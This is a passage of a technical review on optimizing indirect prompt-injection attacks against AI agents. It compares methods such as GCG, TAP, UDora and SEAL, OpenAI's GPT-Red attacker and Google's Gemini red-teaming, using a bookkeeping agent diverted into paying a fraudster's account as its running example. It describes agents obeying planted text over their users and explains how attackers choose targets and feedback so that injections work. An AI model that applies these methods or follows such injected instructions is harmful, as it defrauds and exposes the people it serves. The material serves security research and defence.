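Hofer and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B in the Slack and workspace settings and found that GCG gains little from its gradients. GCG succeeded in about 33 percent of runs with random token proposals and about 25 percent in its standard form. It succeeded at least once on about 67 percent of pairs with random proposals and about 50 percent in its standard form. These two settings contain at most 40 of the 80 pairs, so the results give little reason to think that random proposals are better, but they do make it hard to believe that the gradients helped much.

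A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, so it may poorly predict the effect of replacing one token with another. Hofer and colleagues suspect that the optimization landscape is rough, in which case trying many random replacements explores it more widely than following the gradient. They also argue that an injection's meaning matters more than its exact tokens, which would explain why a language model that writes whole passages beats both versions of GCG.

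The test can't show whether a long run destroys the gradient. Both versions ranked their candidates by GCG's usual score, the probability of an agreeing reply, which involves no tool calls or intermediate reasoning. The experiment changed only how the program generated candidates, not the length of the run, and neither version had to learn from the final outcome.

Gradients also seem to give little advantage when the target comes directly after the prompt, as it does in a jailbreak. Hofer and colleagues cite RAILS, a jailbreaking method that uses no gradients and performs as well as methods that do. How well a search would work if it had to rank candidates by complete runs, with or without gradients to propose them, is a separate question that depends mostly on the cost of those runs.

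### What complete runs would cost

In this study, GCG took 800 steps and evaluated 256 candidates at each, or 204,800 candidates per search. A search lasted about an hour and a half on one high-end graphics processor, so each candidate took roughly 26 milliseconds. This speed was possible only because the program never let the agent act on the candidates.

If each candidate needed one full 30-second rollout, one search would take 6.1 million seconds of running time, or 71 days. An agent could also be faster or much slower than this. A hundred agents working in parallel could finish in 17 hours, but the total computing would be the same. At one cent per rollout, the search would cost about $2,000. Repeating the whole single-task experiment, with four searches on each of 80 pairs, would take 65.5 million rollouts and cost about $655,000.

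Running each of the 200,000 candidates once would give a single "yes" or "no" for each. If most candidates worked about 1 percent of the time, about 99 percent of the answers would be "no", and a "yes" would hardly distinguish a good text from a lucky one. Six rollouts per candidate would raise the total to 1.2 million per search, and the program would still choose badly between similar texts.

Nobody would run GCG this way, but the estimate shows that when rollouts are the limit, the program has to try far fewer texts and choose them far better. TAP's settings in the same study allow roughly a hundred candidates per search, about two thousand times fewer than GCG's, because a language model can make a large and sensible change in a single edit.

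TAP also avoided full runs during its search. A judge scored the agent's first response after it read the injection, and complete runs came only in the final test. This made the search quick, but when the judge predicted success on Qwen3-4B, it was right only about half the time. Hofer and colleagues say they used 80 of the more than 900 pairs in AgentDojo because iterative optimization takes so much compute.

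They also raise the possibility of running shorter searches and restarting more often. Citing work on jailbreaks, they note that sampling the target repeatedly can partly replace improving the prompt. An attack with a 4.7 percent success rate would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 62 percent of the time. But real attempts on one company are unlikely to be independent. If the agent's instructions make it check every account number against the company's records, later documents will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

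### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

Another way to need fewer runs is to learn more from each one. OpenAI described a system that does this in December 2025, built to find weaknesses in the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, end to end with reinforcement learning.

Before committing to an attack, the attacker model can send a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text and returns the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the text, then runs the simulation again, and may repeat this several times. OpenAI points out that this gives richer feedback than a single pass or fail.

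In the bookkeeping case, the attacker could learn from the record of one failed run that the plan broke down at step 5. The attacker may misread the record, but it can test its interpretation directly by changing the text and simulating again.

Training can carry lessons from one task to another, so a model that has practised on easier targets may produce its first success on a hard one sooner than a search that starts from nothing. Rare success is still just as much of a problem for the hardest tasks. But much of the computation for full runs now happens during training, and a company with enough computing power can then use the trained model for many later attacks.

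OpenAI gives its own attacker the agent's full reasoning, and says this privileged access is meant to keep the company ahead of external adversaries. It withholds that reasoning from external users, who can still see what Atlas does in their own accounts. The internal attacker's results therefore show what a very well-informed adversary could find, and probably overstate what others would find with the same effort.

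OpenAI supported its claim of harmful workflows over tens or even hundreds of steps with one demonstration, the resignation letter. It did not report success rates, the number of attempts behind each success, or how common the workflows of hundreds of steps were. The claim establishes that such attacks exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often they work.

A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, so a hundred steps may amount to filling in a few forms. A long harmful workflow is also different from a long delay before the harm begins. In the demonstration, the agent read the email, accepted the instruction and started on the letter. Writing and sending it could have taken a hundred steps, but the attack had already succeeded when the agent accepted the instruction. The bookkeeping agent is harder to attack because it keeps doing its normal work for several steps and could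 correct itself at any of them.

If each step of a hundred-step workflow had a 90 percent chance of going as the attacker intended, the attack would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need a 99.3 percent chance at each step. A rate that high is much more plausible for an agent that has adopted the attacker's task as its own and is good at finishing tasks than for one that reconsiders at every step whether to go along.

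Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, raised a different objection when Nolan (2025) interviewed him for *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. He argued that automated attackers can catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic", since the agent still has no clear limits on whose instructions it should follow. His objection is about the defence and doesn't address how good the attacker is.

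### GPT-Red and later figures

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, reports numbers for a later attacker. This model learns by self-play, attacking a varied group of defending agents while they train to resist it and still finish their own tasks. It may alter only one tool result or a small set of unprivileged files. It can query the defender repeatedly and sometimes sees the whole trajectory, often with the probability the defender gave to each token the defender wrote.

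Those probabilities help when success is rare. Suppose the bookkeeping agent reaches step 6 and pays the usual account, but the model had given the attacker's account a probability of 3 percent. Someone who can look up that probability gets it from one run, while someone who sees only the payments would need a hundred or more repetitions of that last step to estimate it. The probability applies only to that step, following that particular history. It doesn't measure how often a run gets that far with the attacker's number still available to the agent.

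Wallace and colleagues also avoid running each task from the beginning. They interrupt a defender's run at the point where the injected text belongs, insert the attack and resume from there. In the bookkeeping case, every run would start at step 2 with the document already open. This avoids repeating the earlier steps and removes their randomness, but the success rate then leaves out the chance that the agent would never have opened the document. Everything after the insertion still has to run, and for delayed harm those steps take most of the compute.

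One study compared an attacker that could revise its text after each query with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that could revise succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. This is good evidence that feedback helps more than repetition. But in the conversations tested, the attack tried to make the model break an instruction in its next reply, so the result doesn't establish how much feedback helps when the harm comes many steps later.

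Wallace and colleagues' training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models, and they call it the largest documented safety training run. In a replica of a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios and human testers in 13 percent, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of the gap comes from access to the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack blind, and much better once it could query the target.

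OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4 percent in the same competition setting. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 84 percent, which counts scenarios in which some attack worked. The new rate is an average over attempts, so it is lower whenever the attacker fails a few times before succeeding. On sets of attacks that Wallace and colleagues had held back for their strength or their unfamiliar settings, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent. All these figures average over different kinds of scenarios, so we can't tell from them whether success becomes rarer as the gap between text and harm grows.

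In one trial outside the laboratory, GPT-Red attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system and first practised on a closely matching simulation, where it could watch the agent's tool calls. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker with a copy this good can therefore do its many full runs on the copy and attack the real target only at the end. Most outsiders can't get such a copy, and attacks developed on a poor substitute can work badly on the real target, as Hofer and colleagues found when they transferred GCG texts.

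A case from September 2026 comes closer to the problem of delayed harm. OpenAI had found injections that make an agent copy the injected text into its own messages or files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one in which an agent in a simulated Slack workspace followed a chain of messages before it acted. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade report on the same research, says the messages gradually drew the agent away from the user's task through a series of lookups that seemed related to it. GPT-5.5, working inside a coding agent, found the attack, and the target was also GPT-5.5.

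A chain like this partly avoids the problem of delay, because the agent reads new text from the attacker at each stage and no single passage has to keep its influence through a long stretch of unrelated work. The attacker can also check each stage separately. But the attacker has to get several messages in front of the agent, which the sender of one doctored bill cannot do.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that the newer GPT-6 Sol was 97.13 percent robust to indirect injection. If that meant a 2.87 percent chance of failure on every attempt, 24 independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. If the failures were all in a few kinds of task, an attacker working on any other kind could try 24 times without success. The average is the same in both cases, so telling them apart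 would require results from repeated runs of each task.

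## The agent's reasoning between injected text and action

If the company's records never changed, the attacker knew the user's request, and the agent always wrote its most probable next word, one run would show exactly what effect a document has. The document would still be hard to improve, because the agent writes notes at steps 3, 4 and 5, and every new version of the document leads to different notes.

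### Notes that change with the document

Tool results complicate credit assignment less than the agent's reasoning does. An attacker with a copy of the system could keep the records identical while testing a hundred documents, but could not do the same with the agent's notes.

Split what the agent writes at one step into its reasoning, z, and its tool call, c. With the rest of the conversation held fixed, the probability of the call given a planted text x is

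P(c | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(c | x, z)

The injected text appears in both factors. It affects which reasoning the agent writes and, because it stays in the conversation, what the agent does after that reasoning. Statisticians call a variable in z's position a mediator.

A change to the injected text can make the agent more likely to record the attacker's account in its notes but make theft less likely to follow. Suppose document A gets the account into the notes in 40 percent of runs. Of those runs, 60 percent end in theft, compared with 2 percent of the others, so A succeeds in about 25 percent of all runs. The attacker then makes the passage more insistent. The new version, document B, gets the account into the notes in 70 percent of runs, but the agent often adds that the change of account looks odd, and only 20 percent of those runs end in theft. B succeeds in about 15 percent of all runs.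 An attacker who assumed that the notes would lead to theft as often as before would have predicted 43 percent.

### Why agreeing phrases suit chatbots

GCG's original target, a phrase of agreement, makes sense for a chatbot. The model generates each word based on the words before it, so an answer that begins with agreement usually continues with the content the attacker wants.

Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *UDora*, give two reasons why a fixed opening is a poor target when attacking an agent. Developers train or prompt agents to reason at length before acting, so the action seldom comes straight after the opening. Agents' writing also varies with the model and its instructions, so a phrase that one agent might plausibly use may be very unnatural for another.

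A search can therefore improve its score substantially while barely making the attack more likely to succeed. If y* is the fixed phrase, the route through it contributes P(y* | x) · P(c | x, y*) to the probability of the harmful call c. Suppose a new text raises the probability of the phrase from one in a trillion to one in a million. GCG's score is logarithmic, so it improves by almost 14 points. But the agent still almost never writes the phrase, and this route adds at most one in a million to the chance of the call. Even if the agent did write the phrase, it could change course in the reasoning that follows.

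Zhang and colleagues found that GCG succeeds much more often when a model calls a tool without reasoning first. They tested it on two small open models using AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful user requests. GCG succeeded 99.4 percent of the time on Ministral 8B, which tended to call the tool immediately even when told to reason first, and 60.8 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap fits their explanation, but Ministral also complied with 81.8 percent of the requests without any attack, compared with 39.8 percent for Llama.

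### A target that moves with the reasoning

UDora builds its target from reasoning that the agent has just written. It lets the agent respond to the current planted text, finds places in the response where the name of the attacker's tool or product could plausibly have come up, and inserts the name there. It then searches for a planted text that makes the name more likely in those places. The agent responds to the new text, and UDora builds a new target from that response, so the search doesn't rely for long on a transcript that no longer matches the planted text.

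Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, give a mathematical reason for a moving target. For J, the probability of harm, their result can be written

∇ log J(x) = E_π[∇ log P(τ | x)], where π(τ) = P(τ | x) · R(τ) / J(x)

Because R is zero for harmless runs, π is the distribution of the agent's own harmful runs under the current text. For small changes to the text, making those runs more likely, each weighted by how often it occurs, is the same as making harm more likely. The distribution changes with the text, so the attacker has to replace the target runs. UDora's edited reasoning substitutes for harmful runs the attacker doesn't yet have.

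Zhang and colleagues tested UDora on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants requests in tool results, and on 60 cases in the simulated shop WebShop. Their agents always wrote the most probable next word. Xu and colleagues later repeated the tests with words drawn at random, as most agents in use do. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Attack | InjecAgent, original | InjecAgent, repeated | WebShop, original | WebShop, repeated |
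|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | 57% | not tested | 8.5% | not tested |
| GCG | 77% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| UDora, inserting names one by one | 93% | 44% | 56.75% | 18.3% |
| UDora, inserting several at once | 81% | 46% | 33.25% | 16.7% |
| UDora, success in any setting | 99% | not tested | 61.75% | not tested |

UDora's best-known figure, 99 percent on InjecAgent, is the share of cases in which at least one of eight settings worked. Individually, the settings scored between 75 and 92 percent, the lowest slightly below GCG's 77. Much of the gain comes from the extra attempts. The four settings that insert several names at once scored 75 to 81 percent each, but at least one of them worked in about 96 percent of cases.

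Random sampling probably explains part of the drop in the repeated tests. UDora's search stops as soon as the agent's most probable response contains the attacker's action, and at that point the action may be only slightly more likely than the alternative. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the original searches started from text already optimized on a practice example, while Xu and colleagues started theirs from scratch.

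In the repeated tests, a GCG variant that scores the harmfulness of sampled responses did as well as UDora on InjecAgent with Llama (47 percent). On Ministral, ordinary GCG was slightly ahead, at 31 percent against 27 and 28 for the other two. UDora had a clear lead over both only in WebShop. Xu and colleagues may have tuned the older methods less carefully than their own, which builds targets from several sampled responses at once. Their method reached 27 percent on WebShop with Llama when it used three responses for each update, but only 5 percent when it used one. A target taken from a single response may fit reasoning that the agent would rarely repeat.

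WebShop is closer to the bookkeeping case than InjecAgent is, because the agent was going to choose a product anyway and the attack only changes which one. In the original tests on Llama, UDora got the agent to click on a product with the wrong attributes in 87 percent of cases, and on an otherwise suitable product at least a thousand times the normal price in 67 percent. When both the price and the type of product were wrong, the rate was 13 percent. There were only 15 cases of each kind, but the agent seems to have been harder to mislead when the attacker's choice conflicted with the request in more than one way.

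### What UDora's successes include

In UDora, Zhang and colleagues assume full access to the open models and, for commercial agents, access to at least the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. They acknowledge that the attack may fail where a company returns only text.

In all these tests, the action that counted came directly after the agent read the planted text. On InjecAgent, success meant deciding to use the attacker's tool. Half of the cases were data thefts, which take two steps, and the tests covered only the first. In one of the paper's examples, the planted text asked the agent to book a medical appointment. The agent called the targeted appointments tool, but only to list existing appointments.

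Zhang and colleagues also attacked an email assistant that was built with Microsoft's AutoGen software and ran on GPT-4o. An attacker's email asked for the user's five most recent messages, and the assistant refused. The researchers then added a string to the email, which they had optimized using only the word probabilities that GPT-4o returned. With the string added, the assistant fetched the messages and, in a later step, sent their contents to the attacker.

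The search optimized the string only to trigger the tool that fetches messages, not to cause the leak. The leak followed because the email had asked for both steps and the assistant continued after the first. This shows that optimizing for an early action can be enough to cause a later harm. The paper does not report how often the second step followed the first, and the assistant, unlike the bookkeeping agent, had no unrelated work to do in between.

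*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the moving target to a different kind of harm, in which the agent completes its task correctly but wastes a great deal of time. The first stage optimizes a text to make the agent visit a web page that the attacker controls, and lets the target's wording change to suit the agent's own way of writing. Material on the page then draws the agent into long, unnecessary reasoning. A shopping agent using Llama 3.1 70B took 325 seconds instead of its usual 30, while its accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

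The first stage's score does not include the slowdown, but the second stage measures it by running the agent to the end for each candidate page. The tests on each page used several random seeds, so a full search could take around a thousand runs. This is practical partly because reasoning length varies by degree, so even a weak page gives the program a result to improve on. The attacker can also show the agent a second text at the moment it matters.

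Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing the target on the same shopping agent. A fixed opening led to the page visit 49 percent of the time, and a target placed at the best point in the agent's reasoning did so 74 percent of the time. The gap was smaller in their main comparison, where GCG, which uses a fixed target, succeeded 82 to 85 percent of the time on this agent and model, UDora 91 to 94 percent, and OTora 93 to 95 percent. The moving target also needed far fewer rounds of search, about 50 to 80 compared with 240 to 260 for GCG. A fixed target was therefore slower and somewhat less reliable for producing a nearby action, but it still often worked.

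### Models that reason at length

Most of this work used small models that write a few sentences before acting. Reasoning models, which are trained to write hundreds or thousands of words before answering, have since become standard, but research on optimizing attacks has been slow to adopt them. *Pair-Aware Optimization*, published in October 2026, still used two 8-billion-parameter models and turned off thinking mode in the one that had it.

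Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured what thinking changes. They replayed runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, up to the moment when the agent first reads the injection. From each of these situations they ran the agent to the end four or eight times. If p(s) is the share of runs from situation s in which the agent follows the injection, and ȳ is the overall average, then

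V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

V is the share of the variation in outcomes that was already fixed when the agent read the injection. It is 1 if the situation fully determines the outcome, and 0 if all situations carry the same risk.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose thinking can be switched on or off, V was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it. Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various points and let the agent continue from each point several times. In the banking tasks, 66 percent of the variation was fixed when the agent read the injection, 78 percent after it had written 30 percent of its reasoning, and 87 percent after 70 percent. The agent's written reasoning therefore helps determine what it does, rather than merely justifying a choice it has already made.

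A search that tests each text only once will therefore make more mistakes when the agent thinks. Tests with thinking switched off also poorly predict how vulnerable the agent is with thinking switched on. Across situations, vulnerability in the two modes had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed.

An agent's written reasoning doesn't always show what the agent will do. Jia and colleagues describe a run in which the injection was an instruction to change a password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had mentioned neither the password nor the injection, yet it changed the password in that run and in all four continuations. A search that rewards signs of the attack in the reasoning would have scored this injection as a failure.

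Longer reasoning doesn't reliably protect agents either. Thinking lowered the rate at which Qwen3-8B followed injections from 42 to 32 percent, but raised it from 62 to 80 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6 to 51 percent for a small Nemotron model. An agent can use the extra reasoning to notice that an injection conflicts with the user's request, or to convince itself that the attacker's claims are true.

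Larger reasoning models can be vulnerable to text that resembles their own reasoning. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) asked agents to summarize a business document containing a hidden attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried it out in full. Attacks written as ordinary instructions failed in all 400 runs. When the researchers wrote them in the style of a model's own reasoning, they succeeded in up to 50 percent of runs on MiniMax-M2.5 and 16 percent on GLM-5.2, open models with 230 and 750 billion parameters.

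The 50 percent success rate was for the longer of two malicious tasks, which required several tool calls in a row. On GLM-5.2, that task succeeded in at most 2 percent of runs. Text in one model's style usually worked less well on the other. The researchers used no optimizer, so optimizing the text to affect the agent's reasoning might work better. But these agents took up the attacker's task soon after reading the document, so the results give little evidence about whether the text's influence can last while an agent does other work.

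Attacks succeed less often against the strongest commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent and depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's own tests, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded against its browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on and no extra safeguards. Safeguards cut this to 0.5 percent. The Decoder reported no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

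These figures are good evidence that agents that reason can still resist attacks, but they don't test UDora's approach at its most effective, because companies often withhold the token probabilities and reasoning it uses.

### Reasoning spread over many steps

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack over a 20-round task, with reasoning and a tool call in each round. The attacker supplied a malicious tool with instructions in its description to use it whenever a certain kind of text appeared. The researchers made that text appear once per run, in a different round each time. Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the tool from the start. The 72-billion-parameter version sometimes used it in early rounds but hardly ever in later ones.

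The researchers then added a few words about the injected text to the start of the agent's reasoning and changed nothing else. Qwen-2.5-7B now used the malicious tool about 90 percent of the time, in both early and late rounds. The instruction had been in the conversation throughout, so the attack had lacked only a mention of it in the reasoning just before the call.

SEAL optimizes the planted text so that the agent writes such words itself. Across seven scenarios on Qwen-2.5-7B, it succeeded in 39 of 52 runs, while UDora, adapted to the same task, succeeded in 7. On Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 47 and 23, but the unoptimized malicious tool succeeded in 38, so not every model shows the failure over many rounds. Zhou and colleagues also report that texts optimized on these small models worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

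Like GCG, SEAL targets a fixed phrase, so the objection to fixed phrases doesn't apply to all of them. Agreement is a poor target because an agent doesn't normally agree to something before making a tool call. A fixed phrase can work if the agent might plausibly say it on the way to the attacker's action.

SEAL's attack stays ready for many rounds, but the reasoning it produces only has to affect the tool call in the same round. In the bookkeeping case, the notes at step 3 have to influence the notes at steps 4 and 5, and the attacker's account has to persist despite a record that contradicts it. Jia and colleagues could measure this influence by cutting the reasoning at each later step and rerunning the agent from there. So far they have cut it only at the step where the agent reads the injection, although in their Slack tasks the agent often acted a few turns later.

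Comparing long runs with short ones can't replace that experiment. The *INFUSE* benchmark (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, in 41,824 runs under attack, and found that run length was associated with attack outcomes. The paper states that this association doesn't establish a cause and that controlled experiments are needed. Harder tasks take more steps, but carrying out an attacker's request also adds steps, so a run may be long because the attack succeeded.

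## The first deviating action as a substitute target

Most of the searches described so far stop monitoring the agent soon after it reads the planted text. TAP's judge scored the agent's first response, and UDora stopped as soon as the attacker's action appeared. Both optimize a surrogate objective, an easier target that stands in for the real one. The usual surrogate is the first deviating action, the earliest action that serves the attacker and that the agent would have been unlikely to take without the injection. In the bookkeeping case, this could be copying the attacker's account number into the notes at step 3, three steps before any money moves.

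### An exact definition

Identifying an action that is "unlikely without the injection" requires comparing probabilities, because normal runs differ from one another. With an unaltered bill, the agent may look up the purchase order before the earlier payments in one run and after them in the next. Comparing an attacked run with a single recorded normal run would count that change of order as a deviation.

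Exact wording doesn't work as the unit of comparison either, since any particular sentence in the notes is improbable with or without an attack. We therefore have to group actions into kinds, such as "records the attacker's account as the supplier's" or "opens the payroll file". Let h be the conversation so far, and let h° be the same conversation with ordinary text in place of the planted passage. An action of kind k at step t is a deviating action if it raises the chance of eventual harm (its credit A_t is positive) and

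P(k | h°_{t−1}) ≤ ε

where ε is a small threshold, such as 1 percent. The first deviating action is the earliest one in the run.

The comparison is cleanest at the first deviation because the agent has done nothing unusual before then, so h° is a conversation it could plausibly have produced without the injection. At later steps, h° still contains whatever the injection made the agent write. If the attacker's account number is already in the notes, the agent may well pay that account at step 6 even with the original bill restored.

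A tester has to choose ε and should report it, because a stricter threshold can move the first deviating action to a later step. To be 95 percent confident that an action's rate is below 1 percent, for example, a tester needs about 300 continuations from h° in which the action never occurs.

A single run cannot show for certain that the injection caused the action, because the agent sometimes takes the same action without an injection. If the agent takes the action in 0.5 percent of normal runs and 40 percent of attacked runs, the injection raises the rate by 39.5 percentage points and is responsible for nearly all the cases in the attacked runs.

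### Three hard cases

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to email a file of customers' bank details to a stranger, and the agent must open the file first. The agent opens this file in 40 percent of normal runs to check an account, and the injection raises that to 70 percent. Opening the file is too common in normal runs to count as a deviating action, even though the injection makes it more likely. The first deviating action comes later, perhaps when the agent addresses an email to the stranger. If the user had asked only for a summary of the week's meetings, the agent would hardly ever open the file in normal runs, so opening it would count as a deviating action.

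When Hofer and colleagues used TAP, the user's task and the attacker's goal sometimes required the same tool call. In those cases, their judge looked for other signs of which task the agent was following and gave a fairly high score if it found none. An injected text with no effect could therefore score quite well.

Many agents store notes that they read again in later sessions. Writing a note is routine for these agents, so the definition of a deviating action has to include the note's content. For example, a note that lists the attacker's account as the supplier's current one is a deviation, because in a normal run the agent has no source for that number. Searching notes for the number isn't enough to detect this, since a warning about a suspicious account would contain it too. The note also does no harm until the agent uses it, perhaps weeks later, so planting the note and getting the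 agent to act on it need separate success rates.

The third case is the bookkeeping attack, in which the agent makes an ordinary payment with one changed argument, the account number. At step 6, it calls the same tool for the same amount as in a normal run. Comparing only tool names shows no deviation, and comparing account numbers as well shows one only at the payment, which is itself the harm. A tester who sees only tool calls therefore has no early target, but one who can read the agent's notes may find one at step 3.

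In the bill-reading attack on GPT-5, the model deviated when it adopted the attacker's payment details, but it asked the user to confirm, so the user could still prevent the harm.

### Why searches use an early action

An early action takes less computation to observe. In the bookkeeping case, a program that starts each run with the document already open has to run four more steps to reach the payment, but only one to reach the notes.

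An early action is also usually more common than the harm, so comparing two injections takes fewer runs. Suppose two injections cause the early action in 60 and 50 percent of runs, and a tenth of those runs end in theft. By the formula used earlier for comparing success rates, telling the injections apart takes about 380 runs of each if the program counts early actions, and about 8,100 if it counts thefts, which occur in 6 and 5 percent of runs. Each run must also be four times as long to count thefts, so counting them takes about 85 times as many steps in total.

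The early action is often also necessary for the harm. For example, an agent can't email a file it has never opened or retrieved. In such cases, the rate of the early action is an upper limit on the rate of harm, so a search can safely discard any text that never causes the early action. But knowing this limit isn't enough to tell which of the remaining texts is best.

### When the two rankings agree

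Every theft that the injection causes involves some deviating action, if only the payment itself. But a search has to choose in advance which early action to look for. Call the chosen action E. The probability of harm then has two parts:

P(H | x) = P(E | x) · P(H | E, x) + P(H and not E | x)

The factor P(H | E, x) is the completion rate, the probability that the harm follows once the early action has occurred. The last term covers harm that occurs without the early action. For example, the agent may leave the attacker's account number out of its notes at step 3, then go back to the supplier's document at step 6 and copy it from there.

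Ranking injections by E is guaranteed to rank them by harm if two conditions hold:

- The completion rate is the same for every injection, and greater than zero.
- There is no other route to harm.

Under these conditions, P(H | x) is P(E | x) multiplied by a constant, so whatever raises one raises the other. Weaker conditions also preserve the ranking of injections. Another route to harm can exist if it adds the same amount for every injection, and completion rates can vary if they rise with the rate of the early action. But a searcher who has measured only the early action has no evidence that either condition holds.

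Now take two injections that differ in their completion rates:

| | Early action | Completion rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection A | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Injection B | 30% | 50% | 15% |

A search that counts early actions will choose A, although B causes two and a half times as much theft. More runs make this mistake more certain, because they measure the 60 and 30 percent rates more precisely. Like A, the more insistent document in the earlier example did better on the early action but led to less theft. It got the account into the notes more often.

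Relying on the surrogate here can overstate or understate the risk of theft. Reporting A's 60 percent as that risk overstates A's harm tenfold. Running A to the end gives its correct rate, 6 percent, but treating that as the most an attacker could achieve understates the danger, because the search has already discarded B.

If harm can occur only after the early action, ranking texts by how often they cause that action selects the wrong one whenever the difference in completion rates (how often the early action leads to harm) outweighs the difference in early-action rates. For example, if text A causes the early action twice as often as text B, but B's completion rate is five times as high, B causes harm 2.5 times as often even though A ranks higher. The ranking also becomes less useful as a search improves. Once all the surviving texts cause the early action in 85 to 95 percent of runs, those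 rates differ by at most 12 percent in relative terms, and a slightly larger difference in completion rates is enough to reverse the order.

Large differences in completion rate take few runs to detect. About 20 runs of each text, continued to the end after the early action has occurred, are enough to tell a rate of 10 percent from one of 50 percent. A search can therefore use the early action to narrow the candidates and a few complete runs to choose among those that remain.

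Another route to harm can mislead a search just as badly. An injection C might get the attacker's account into the notes in only 5 percent of runs, half of which end in theft. In a tenth of the remaining runs, the agent copies the number straight from the document at step 6. C would therefore cause theft in 12 percent of all runs, twice as often as A, but a search based on the notes would discard it first.

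Figures from Hofer and colleagues give a rough idea of how real agents compare. Their judge, which used only the first response, never missed an attack that succeeded, so they found no sign of another route to harm. When it predicted success, it was right 52 percent of the time on Qwen3-4B and 29 percent on GPT-5. These percentages resemble completion rates but also include the judge's mistakes. If the judge predicted success in half of all runs, about 26 percent of runs would end in harm on Qwen3-4B and 15 percent on GPT-5. The averages don't show whether completion rates differ between injections on the same model, as they do in the case of A and B, where the difference misleads the search.

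### Google's single-call objective

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) describes how Google red-teams its own Gemini models, attacking them to find weaknesses. The researchers invented conversations that contained a secret, such as the user's passport number or a password reset token. The user then asked for a summary of an email or a meeting invitation in which the researchers had planted an attack. The attack succeeded if Gemini responded with a tool call that emailed the secret to the attacker or put it in the description of a calendar event that the attacker had shared.

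Under this definition, the early action and the harm are the same event. The completion rate is therefore 100 percent and there is no other route to the harm, so neither factor can distort the ranking. Even so, the team had trouble finding a score to guide the search.

Two of its search methods used the model's probability of making the desired call. One took the average log-probability of the call's tokens and subtracted the same average for a refusal. Shi and colleagues report that this score didn't reliably predict whether the model would make the call. It also penalized harmless differences, such as a different style of quotation mark, and an average can hide a single very unlikely token.

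An invented example shows how serious that last fault can be. Suppose the desired call has 30 tokens. The model gives the first one, which opens the tool call, a probability of one in a thousand, and each of the others 99 percent. The geometric average is about 79 percent per token. A refusal of ten tokens at 70 percent each has a lower average, so the call scores higher, even though the model is nearly 40 times more likely to write the refusal.

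In a separate test, the researchers made small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of one planted text and kept the version that worked best. Over 100 search steps, its success rate on new conversations rose from 4 to 32 percent, while the probability of the call correlated little with success. This was one text in one scenario, but it shows that a score can fail to predict success even when no steps come between the scored action and the harm.

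In this study, TAP measured how closely the model's actual output matched the desired call, without using probabilities. It had the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 scenarios, but it also searched differently from the other methods, so this measure may not explain its success.

Gemini often called the tool the attacker wanted but put a placeholder where the secret should have been. Shi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the texts that produced such calls were worth developing. The call is harmless as it stands, and the model may not be close to including the secret even though the call resembles the desired one.

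They tested only attacks that needed one additional call, and they think some of the defences probably overfit to that simple setting. In one calendar scenario, a warning placed after the retrieved content cut TAP's success rate from 100 to 10.8 percent. If the bookkeeping agent received such a warning only once, when it opened the document, three lookups would come between the warning and the payment. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the warning would work against delayed harm.

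### A stated intention or an exact call

Hofer and colleagues found that GCG attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded more often when they targeted a statement of intent than when they targeted an exact tool call, even though the call is closer to the harm. Attacks optimized to make the agent say it would carry out the attacker's goal succeeded in about 13 percent of runs, compared with about 5 percent for those optimized to produce the exact text of the call.

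They attribute the difference to the format of tool calls, which take many tokens and fail if the syntax is slightly wrong. Much of GCG's optimization may go toward brackets and quotation marks that the agent would get right anyway once it had decided to act. A statement of intent is shorter and closer to what a model normally writes at that point. It is less tied to the harm, since an agent can announce an action without taking it, but the search can optimize for it much more easily.

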